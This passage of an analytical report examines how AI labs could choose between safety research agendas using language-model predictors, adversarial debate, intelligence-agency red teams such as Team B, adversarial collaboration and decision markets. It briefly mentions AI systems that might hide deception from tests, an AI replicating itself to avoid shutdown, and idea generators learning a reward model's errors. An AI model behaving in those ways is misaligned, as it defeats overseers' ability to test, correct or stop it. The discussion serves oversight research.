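*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) raises another objection, that comparing papers with different goals lets a model rely on cues such as a popular topic. Its model takes a research goal and an idea, and assigns the idea to one of five levels of citations per year. It is right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5. But the levels are the same for all of computer science, so a model could still do well by learning which goals are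 popular.

In two other projects, models predict what researchers will study next. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, score a proposal by how closely it matches the most similar later paper. They call this score a surrogate for quality, not a complete measure of it. In Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, the Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, and a broad forecast is easier to fulfil. Neither measure can identify a good direction that nobody took. Bad directions can also score well. If most of the field moved into interpretability, a proposal for agenda A would score well even if the tools it produced were useless.

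A better test of quality would use pairs in which the better idea is the less popular one. For example, an experimenter could pair ideas that performed well on benchmarks but attracted few citations with ideas that performed poorly but attracted many, and see which Scientific Judge ranks higher. This would still test only measurable performance, but Scientific Judge could not get the right answers by predicting popularity.

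### Ideas that look better on paper

Tong and colleagues found that Scientific Thinker's ideas won 81.5 per cent of comparisons with ideas from the same model before training. When they used an ordinary model as the judge during training, the figure was 73 per cent, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. In both cases other language models decided which idea had more potential, and nobody carried the ideas out.

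An idea that looks good on paper may look worse once it has been tested. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had researchers carry out ideas written by experts and by a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than the experts' before the work was done, but the scores for the model's ideas fell further afterwards, which closed the gap.

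Before an experiment is run, debaters can judge only the written proposal. An opponent may foresee some of the practical problems, such as a missing comparison or a step that costs too much. But a language model that is better at writing attractive ideas than workable ones may also be better at defending the attractive ones.

### Choosing what to do next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested language models on choosing research directions, not on predicting their outcomes. They gave eight models the goal and main results of each of 19 recent machine-learning papers. The models then chose between a next step that the paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs of options in both orders.

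Models saw each pair of directions in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. In the rest, their choice changed with the order. Random answers would give 25, 25 and 50 per cent respectively, so the models had fairly stable preferences.

Nobody knows whether the authors' direction would have been more valuable than the alternative, so a model that matches their choice may still be wrong. Authors may list a next step because it is convenient or because a reviewer asked for it. Their direction also has an advantage because it was written for the project. In 64 of the 80 pairs, its text was closer to the description of the research, so a program that simply picked the closer text, without judging the merit of either direction, would match the authors 80 per cent of the time, more often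 than any of the models.

People did not agree much with the authors either. In a pilot with ten participants, 58 of 95 choices (61 per cent) matched the authors'. Trehan and Chopra do not compare this directly with the models' results, because people saw each pair in only one order and judged only 23 pairs. The models' figures imply that they would agree with the authors between 54 and 76 per cent of the time if they too saw each pair in one random order. People's rate of agreement falls within that range, but the pilot is too small to show whether models or people agree more with the authors.

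The models' agreement with one another is more informative. On average, any two models had the same outcome for 61.9 per cent of pairs. Both stably preferred the alternative in 15.6 per cent of pairs, compared with about 7 per cent if their choices had been independent, since each model did so in about 26 per cent. The two OpenAI models shared such a preference in 26.2 per cent of pairs. Some of this agreement may reflect good judgement, since the alternative may sometimes be better, but it could equally come from shared leanings.

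When models preferred the alternative, they often chose to scale up a method or test it more widely. They also often chose a new method where the authors had wanted better data or infrastructure, though the reverse happened too. Trehan and Chopra caution that these counts don't adjust for how often each option was available. Most preferences stayed the same when the prompt changed, so rewording the question would probably not give a laboratory an independent second opinion.

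### What a debate could do with a predictor

A debater could cite a predictor as evidence. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new honesty-training method will beat a simpler one in a pilot study, and a predictor favours the simpler one. If the predictor is right 64 per cent of the time, the judge's probability should fall to

(0.6 × 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.64) ≈ 46%

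If the predictor is right 77 per cent of the time, her probability should fall to 31 per cent. The debaters could then argue about which accuracy applies to this kind of experiment. A judge can examine that question because a predictor can have a record of hundreds of cases. Few researchers have such a record for their hunches.

A second predictor adds less evidence than it seems to. If two predictors are each right 64 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the judge should drop to 32 per cent when they agree. If they always give the same answer, she should stay at the 46 per cent she reached after the first. Because models often share preferences, an overseer should stay closer to 46 per cent unless someone has measured how the predictors' errors overlap. As with researchers' hunches, the laboratory should choose the predictors before the debate.

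A predictor could instead serve as a check on the judge. The laboratory would record the predictor's forecast before the debate and review the case whenever the debate moved the judge to the opposite view. The debate may have revealed something the predictor missed, such as an error in the pilot's code, or the judge may have been misled by a persuasive speech. The overseer can't tell which from the disagreement alone, but she can use it to decide which debates to examine. This works for forecasts of results. The predictor has no record of being right about choices like the one between agendas A and B, so a disagreement there would show only that its opinion differs from the judge's.

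Researchers could also use the benchmarks to test debate. Wen, Si and colleagues collected 1,585 pairs with known results, enough for the missing experiment described earlier, which needs about 356 cases in each of four conditions, or 1,424 in all. Current models may have been trained on the papers those pairs came from, so the experiment would need pairs from newer papers. Collecting them is practical because the procedure is largely automatic. Debate would have to beat the trained predictor as well as the unaided judge, since otherwise a laboratory could get equally good forecasts by using the predictor without running debates.

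Using a predictor to train research agents would make it a weaker check on them, as with any other proxy. To limit this problem, Kale and colleagues use separate sets of papers for the reward model and the idea generator. That reduces the risk of memorisation, but the generator can still learn the reward model's mistakes. A laboratory that wants to check its debates with a predictor should not use that predictor for training at all.

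## Rival teams and red teams in intelligence, from Team B onward

Intelligence agencies, like laboratories choosing a research agenda, get little feedback on their strategic judgements, so some have asked a rival team to argue against the official view. The best-documented case is Team B, a panel of outsiders that in 1976 challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union. Soviet documents have since shown which side was closer to the truth on several points.

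### The experiment of 1976

Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of business executives, retired officers and public figures, thought these estimates understated the threat. In August 1975 its chairman proposed to President Ford a "competitive analysis" in which outsiders would study the agencies' data. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in June 1976.

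The experiment had three outside panels. Two worked on technical questions, Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and the third on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the third panel, and "Team A" means the analysts who wrote the official estimate. Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. In *Team B* (1986), he recalls asking whether he should judge between competing views or advocate one. He says CIA officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that he handed out a letter in which a member of the advisory board set out the experiment's purpose.

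Pipes took two members from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed seven others himself. Team B acknowledged in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that its members were known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Responsibility for this selection is still disputed. Pipes insists that the CIA, not the advisory board, looked for the experts, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* that board members took an active part in choosing them.

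Team B had twelve weeks and the same raw intelligence as Team A. The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November. Pipes recalls that the CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, senior officials and professors, and that one analyst froze when a member of Team B questioned him. With speakers so unevenly matched, an audience would have learned more about them than about the Soviet Union. An AI laboratory can avoid this mismatch by having copies of one model argue both sides, although the copies may share leanings.

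The teams also had different jobs, since Team A had to write the agencies' best estimate and Team B had to argue a case. In December the two leaders presented their findings to the advisory board, which had asked for the experiment because it already thought the estimates were too low. Bush was not a neutral judge either, because he would sign the official estimate.

### What Soviet documents later showed

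Team B concluded that Soviet leaders rejected mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can attack because the other would destroy it in return. It thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking the superiority to do so. It also thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared US estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Podvig does not cover the number of Backfire bombers. The usual figure for that comes from Anne Hessing Cahn, a former US arms-control official who wrote *Killing Détente* (1998), a critical history of the episode.

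| Question | American estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | About 470 m before Team B, about 400 m afterwards | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions that followed | 220–280 m | About 350–400 m |
| Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 (Team B) | 235 (Cahn) |
| SS-X-16 mobile missile | The programme would "continue apace" (Team B) | The Soviet Union never deployed it |
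| Ability to destroy American missiles in their silos | About 75–80% of them in 1981 (official estimate) | The Soviet Union barely reached this level in 1991 |

The agencies at first resisted the outsiders' argument that Soviet missiles were more accurate than officially estimated, but after 1976 they generally assumed that half of the warheads would land within a radius of about 400 metres. The missiles were less accurate than even the old estimate, so the change increased the agencies' error from roughly 200 metres to nearly 300. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo varies roughly with the inverse square of the radius within which half of the warheads land, so the old estimate overstated that power by a factor of about two and the new one by a factor of nearly three.

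The Senate committee considered the technical panels the most rewarding part of the experiment because the two sides listened to each other. But a constructive exchange about missile accuracy seems to have moved the agencies' estimate further from the truth. The agencies might have revised it anyway, and Podvig notes that the change did not matter much by itself. Still, an overseer who judged the exchange by how well the two sides engaged would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

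A forecast can also be reasonable and still turn out wrong. In the mid-1970s Soviet planners did intend to deploy about 260 SS-X-16s, but they were unhappy with the missile and gave it up during arms-control negotiations.

Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike was a Soviet objective. The programmes were mostly meant to ensure that missiles could survive an attack and be ready to retaliate. Soviet engineers were developing guided warheads that would have made the missiles much more accurate, but the leadership did not deploy them. This evidence comes largely from one official's papers, and Podvig doesn't claim that the Soviet programme was benign. Still, the evidence counts strongly against Team B's central conclusion.

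### Evidence that fits both sides

Team B treated the strengthening of Soviet command posts against nuclear attack as clear evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to fight a nuclear war. But a country that only wanted to be able to retaliate would strengthen its command posts too. Suppose the probability of seeing stronger command posts is 0.9 if Soviet leaders plan to win a nuclear war and 0.8 if they plan only to retaliate. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, so an analyst who began 50 per cent sure that they plan to win should end up 53 per cent sure.

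Team B criticised the official estimates for considering each weapons programme in isolation, and its own report combined its findings on ten areas of Soviet activity. Ten pieces of evidence as weak as this one would raise the analyst's probability from 50 to 76 per cent if they were independent, but the programmes were not. Podvig thinks that much of the build-up came from the inertia of the Soviet military industry, which would have produced many programmes at once whatever the leaders intended. In a debate about agendas A and B, an opponent could expose this weakness by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the other side were right.

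Cahn also accused Team B of treating a lack of evidence as evidence. American analysts knew that the Soviet navy was working on ways to detect submarines without sound, but they had not seen a working system. Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed.

It might have, but the failure to see one should have made this less likely. Suppose an analyst gives a 30 per cent chance that the system exists, and thinks that an existing system would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping notice. When nobody sees it, the probability falls to

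(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

Even if the system would certainly have escaped notice, the probability would stay at 30 per cent. Team B had a better argument when it said that the chance of a breakthrough was not zero and asked for a review by neutral scientists.

Debaters could easily make the same mistake when arguing about AI safety. The debater for agenda A could argue that a model showing no signs of deception must be hiding them. The debater could reasonably point out that the tests might miss deception, but a clean result makes deception more likely only if a deceptive model would pass the tests more often than an honest one.

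### Whether a one-sided team was a mistake

Team B's defenders argue that somebody needed to challenge the official view. Pipes says the CIA's analysts engaged in "mirror-imaging", meaning they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what the analysts would have wanted in their place. The estimates had contained serious mistakes. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American long-range missiles, but by 1968 they expected it to overtake the United States soon. By 1976 the CIA had also raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments.

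But the estimates did not always err in one direction. In 1974, two years before Team B, the agencies projected that Soviet land-based missiles would carry about 7,000 to 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. According to Podvig, Soviet planners aimed for 6,200 to 6,500.

The Senate committee supported the idea of outside review but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. It recommended that later panels represent a broad range of opinion. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart went further and called the experiment a political effort to force the agencies to take a bleaker view. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team meant to test a consensus should consist of people who doubt it. He added that a similar experiment in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", an earlier scare about a Soviet lead that did not exist.

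Moynihan's point applies well to debate, where each side is supposed to be partisan. The problem in 1976 was that nobody appointed a team to argue that the official estimate was too high. An overseer who moves part of the way towards every serious challenger will drift towards whichever side she invites challenges from. If a laboratory has split its budget evenly between agendas A and B, and hears only from an advocate who wants more for A, it will probably give A more. It should also hear from someone who wants more for B.

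Accounts differ on how much the experiment changed the estimate. Pipes says that by December Team A agreed with him on every essential point. The Senate committee rejected a press report that the estimate had been completely reversed, and the CIA, in a note attached to the estimate, denied that pressure from Team B had shaped it.

The committee also declined to judge which team was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was defending Team B, and later evidence mostly contradicted Team B, but his objection was sound. A laboratory that reviews its debates only for fairness could approve a procedure that regularly leads it to the wrong answer.

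### Permanent devil's advocates and fresh reviewers

After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a devil's-advocate office to argue against the service's own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the office is staffed by experienced officers. They can send their papers directly to the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block the papers.

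This office opposes whatever the consensus is, so unlike Team B it has no fixed position. If the consensus is right 90 per cent of the time, an office that always opposes it will be wrong 90 per cent of the time. Readers may then start to ignore it, even if its few correct warnings justify keeping it. Israel still had such an office when Hamas launched its surprise attack on 7 October 2023. That one failure doesn't show whether the office is useful, since we would also need to know how often its papers prevented a mistake.

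American agencies also made the practice more permanent. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, created the Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write deliberately unconventional papers. In 2004, after the agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed an intelligence reform law. It requires the director of national intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis", where appropriate. The law does not require anyone to record how often the alternative view proves right.

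In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Several groups reviewed the evidence, including a fresh team under Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that the estimates ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. President Obama later described the odds as fifty-fifty, although the midpoint of that range is about 68 per cent.

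Bin Laden was there, so the optimists were closer, though one outcome is only weak evidence that they had judged the intelligence better. Someone who says 95 per cent gives that outcome only about 2.4 times the probability that someone who says 40 per cent does. The review was probably most useful for showing the president that people who had seen largely the same evidence disagreed about how strong it was. An overseer could similarly have several judges assess a debate separately and look at the range of their answers before averaging them.

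### Experiments on assigned and genuine dissent

None of these cases had a comparison group, but psychologists and management researchers have run controlled experiments on two of the methods involved. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without proposing another. In dialectical inquiry, someone presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. A debate between agendas A and B is closer to dialectical inquiry.

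Charles Schwenk combined the results of these experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from a single expert, but dialectical inquiry was not clearly better than the expert's advice. This fits the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where almost all the benefit of AI debate came from the critic's first statement.

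Experiments on dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy mostly used students and short tasks, and their results differ. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using either method made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. Managers who choose a method by participants' satisfaction could choose one that produces worse recommendations.

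A critic who is playing a role may be less useful than one who sincerely disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) found that groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. This is some support for asking AI models which agenda they prefer before assigning sides, but it is limited because people may respond to a colleague's courage or sincerity in a way they would not to a model's. Team B's members were also sincere, but this did not make their forecasts accurate.

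### Tests of a structured method

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to compare explanations without a human opponent. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA:

1. List the possible explanations.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that is missing but should be there if an explanation is true.
3. Mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
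4. Set aside evidence that fits every explanation, because it cannot help to choose between them.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

This would have helped with the Soviet command posts, because an analyst would have marked them as consistent with both explanations. But the simple version also discards useful information. Suppose a result has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if agenda A is better and a 50 per cent chance if agenda B is better. An analyst might mark it as consistent with both and ignore it. Yet five such results, if independent, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.8⁵, or about 19, which is enough to raise a judge's confidence that agenda A is better from 50 to 95 per cent.

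The method has performed less well in tests than its popularity would suggest. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (2008) that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for their first opinion, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated from the information supplied. Analysts trained in the method were no more accurate than the others, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Correcting the inconsistencies mathematically and averaging the analysts' answers improved accuracy much more.

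These experiments show that a sensible procedure can fail to improve judgement, even when professionals use it. They were small and used artificial problems, so they do not show that the method is useless.

### Running a contest between research agendas

A laboratory could let supporters of each agenda choose their own advocate, so that someone who wants a particular result doesn't pick both sides. It should also have someone argue for options that aren't officially under consideration, since whoever chooses the options can decide the result before the debate begins.

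Both sides need access to the same evidence, but that may not be enough. Teams A and B had the same intelligence, but Team A relied mainly on satellite and electronic data, while Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings. In an AI debate, each debater could list the evidence it considers most important and estimate how likely that evidence would be if its opponent were right. The judge could then see whether they disagree about the facts or about how to interpret them.

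Neither the head of agenda A nor the executive who commissioned the challenge should judge the result. The 1976 Team B experiment had both kinds of judge, since one audience wanted a bleaker estimate and the CIA's director was responsible for the estimate being challenged. A panel with no stake in either agenda would be better, although it may be hard to find one that understands the research.

Someone should also score the forecasts later. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes showed that this is practical by checking 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were generally very good, and the analysts tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified. The researchers could measure this because the analysts had stated their judgements as numerical probabilities.

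Team B made few forecasts that anyone could score in this way. It gave a date for its figure of 500 bombers but wrote "perhaps" instead of a probability, and it gave neither a date nor a probability for its claims about Soviet aims. Podvig published his comparison of Team B's claims with the Soviet documents 32 years later. Debaters for agendas A and B could shorten the wait by stating probabilities for results due within months.

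## Settling research disputes with pilot experiments and conditional forecasts

Experiments that give results within months can help settle a research dispute, as well as show which debater forecasts better. If both debaters say in advance which result would change their minds, the laboratory can run that experiment and act on what it finds. The debaters then only have to identify the crux, the question whose answer would resolve their disagreement. This is easier to supervise, because a judge can see whether two debaters have agreed on a test even if she can't tell which research agenda is better.

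### Opponents who design a test together

Scientists call this adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as researchers with clashing models working together to design studies that test their competing predictions. Daniel Kahneman was its best-known advocate. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), he complained in 2003 that scientific disputes without structure or standards were needlessly bitter and unproductive.

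The Cogitate consortium tested two theories of consciousness this way. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on predictions and pass marks. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results.

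In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the brain.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
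|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | The front as well as the back | The back, with nothing added by the front | Faces and objects differed in both places, but orientation was clear only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back | The front responded only when the image appeared; some sites at the back stayed active, but information about orientation faded |
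| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that recognise faces and objects, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | Neither pattern appeared on the planned measure |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although the same method found it elsewhere. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of steady synchrony.

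The dispute continued anyway. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core that the experiment didn't test, so its proponents can keep the core and revise their claims about where in the brain it operates. The synchrony test was also weak because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas relevant to integrated information theory. A different measure, not planned as the main test, gave results that fitted workspace theory better. The consortium had ranked the predictions by importance but had no formal method for combining the results. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace proponents have since published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026)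 describes plans for further tests of both theories in non-human primates and mice.

Consciousness researchers can wait for those tests, but a laboratory has to set its budget. So before running a pilot, it should agree on what it will do after each possible combination of results, including one where both agendas fail.

AI systems can help opponents design a test of their disagreement. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces also belong to a minority in the viewers' own community. Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments that the researchers refined. The experiments found the additional overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in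 the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the models' contribution is unclear. The question was also much narrower than a choice between agendas A and B.

### Searching for cruxes about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a broader question. In its earlier tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, barely brought the views of specialists and skilled generalist forecasters closer together (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work together for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant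 spent 31.

The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited political responses to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

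Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four into questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. From these answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much a person's forecast would change on average after learning the outcome, and how much the gap between two people's forecasts would narrow.

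One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluation organisation METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent after such a finding, but gave it only a 1 per cent chance. Answers to other popular questions, such as whether AI would speed up economic growth in the next few years, would not change the forecast of the median member of either group.

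Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The groups also had different cruxes. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous technologies or AI systems that sought power, while the concerned group looked more to progress in alignment research. This difference stemmed from a disagreement about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which no event before 2030 was likely to settle.

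Choosing between agendas A and B should be easier, because the laboratory cares about the next few years and not the rest of the century. Rosenberg and colleagues also picked people because they strongly disagreed, and better cruxes may exist. But debaters could easily produce hundreds of plausible cruxes for A and B that would hardly change anyone's mind.

The laboratory also doesn't need its debaters to agree. One sceptic in the study thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. A pilot is useful if it could change what the overseer does, even if both debaters keep their opinions.

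### What a pilot is worth

Suppose agenda A is worth 10 if its interpretability tools keep working on newer models and nothing if they don't, and each outcome has a probability of 0.5. Agenda B is worth 4 for certain. If the laboratory has to choose now, it should fund A, which is worth 5 on average.

A pilot that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not A's tools work, will be favourable half the time. After a favourable result A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the laboratory funds it. After an unfavourable one A is worth only 2, so the laboratory funds B. The average is

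0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

The pilot therefore adds 1 to the expected value, and the laboratory should run it only if it costs less than that. Perfect information would raise the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so no study of this question can be worth more than 2.

If the pilot is right with probability a, it is worth 5a − 3 when a is above 0.6. At 0.6 or below it is worth nothing, because even after a bad result A is worth at least as much as B. The same is true of a debate, so the verdict of a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time about whether A's tools will work has no value. Her verdict would not help after the pilot either, since a favourable pilot and an unfavourable verdict would still leave A worth about 7.3, if the pilot's errors and the judge's are independent. But a debater who spots a flaw in the pilot's design, and so raises its accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, adds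 0.5 to the pilot's value.

Delay reduces the benefit of a pilot. If the pilot takes two of the twelve months available, and the chosen agenda therefore loses a sixth of its value, the average falls from 6 back to 5 and the laboratory gains nothing from the pilot.

### Forecasts about the agenda nobody funds

A pilot tests only part of the choice. For the rest, the laboratory could ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if it chooses a given option. Robin Hanson proposed collecting them through decision markets. Traders would bet on whether agenda A will reach its target if the laboratory funds it, and separately on whether agenda B will if funded. The laboratory would then fund the more promising agenda and cancel all bets on the other.

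Cancelling the bets on the unfunded agenda gives traders a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, explain this with a manager choosing between two developers, and their numbers also work for a laboratory choosing between agendas A and B. Suppose the markets give A a 60 per cent chance of success and B an 80 per cent chance, but a trader believes the true chances are 70 and 80. If she honestly raises A to 70, the laboratory still funds B, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B below 70, the laboratory funds A, and she can expect a profit from her correction. She loses nothing on her false forecast about B, because the bets on B are cancelled.

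Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by having the laboratory choose at random, with some chance of picking every option. If it picks an option with probability p, it multiplies traders' payoffs on that option by 1/p. A trader who would earn s in an ordinary market then expects

p × (s/p) = s

whichever agenda the market favours, so she no longer gains by changing the decision. They prove that no payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every trader unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

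Random choice also helps when forecasters would otherwise treat a decision as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that people asked for a conditional forecast mostly considered what the event would reveal, not only what it would cause. New AI regulations, for example, might make someone more worried because they would suggest that AI had become more dangerous. Similarly, traders might rate A highly because they expect the laboratory to fund it only after good news. If the laboratory chooses by lottery, its choice doesn't depend on the news.

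Payments to traders are a minor expense. With the market settings used for the psychology replications, the most the organisers could lose on a question would rise from about $69 to about $1,390 if an option had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. Having to fund the agenda that looks worse is a bigger drawback. In the pilot example, a 5 per cent chance of doing so lowers the expected value by 0.2 after a favourable result and 0.1 after an unfavourable one, or 0.15 on average. This is small next to the pilot's gain of 1, but about one year in 20 the laboratory would have to spend its budget on an agenda it had just decided against.

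Chen, Kash and colleagues call such a commitment "simply not credible", because managers want to hire the better developer. A research director would be tempted to draw again, and traders who expected this would again have an incentive to lie. The researchers' proof also assumes that traders have no stake in which option wins, which would not hold for an AI model that prefers agenda A. In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), the same researchers also consider asking a single expert to recommend an action. The laboratory could pay that expert a share of the chosen agenda's eventual value, but it would need a way to measure that value and would again depend on one adviser.

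A laboratory could reasonably keep the lottery for small projects, where a bad draw does little harm. For agendas A and B, it could instead ask for forecasts about a pilot of each, run them both, and score every forecast.

### When pilots mislead

Small experiments don't always predict large ones. One of the best methods that Claude agents found in the weak-to-strong experiments made no measurable difference when researchers tried it on a production model. Suppose a pilot is right about small models 80 per cent of the time, and small models match large ones on this point two times in three. The pilot is then right about large models with probability

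0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

and, in the example above, it is worth nothing. Running the pilot on several sizes of model would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow, although the pattern could still break at the next size.

Pilots also work badly for agendas that take years to show their value, like the theoretical agenda D or the medical research that pulled ahead only after four or five years of funding. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the most informative question for the median concerned participant was about economic growth by 2070. It was more than twice as informative as any question due by 2030.

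Testing a slow agenda early can be worse than not testing it. Suppose agenda A would pass a six-month pilot 30 per cent of the time if it is sound and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. After a failure, A still has a 42 per cent chance of being sound and is worth about 4.2, slightly more than B, so the laboratory should fund A whatever the pilot finds. If it treats a failure as decisive and switches to B, its average result is 4.8, compared with 5 if it had funded A without running the pilot.

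### A procedure for agendas A and B

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but a laboratory could carry it out with current models:

1. Judges and researchers privately record which agenda they prefer and how confident they are. Supporters of each agenda choose its debater, and a third debater argues for funding neither.
2. Each debater summarises the opposing case until its opponent accepts the summary. It then names results, obtainable within six months, that would change its recommendation, and estimates how likely each result is if its opponent is right.
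3. The overseer drops every proposed test that couldn't change her decision. She compares the value of the others with their cost, including the delay.
4. The debaters agree on a pilot for each agenda, a pass mark and what the laboratory will do after each combination of results. A team with no stake in either agenda runs both pilots, on more than one size of model.
5. Before the results arrive, the debaters, judges and researchers forecast both pilots. The laboratory scores all the forecasts and keeps the record for the next decision.
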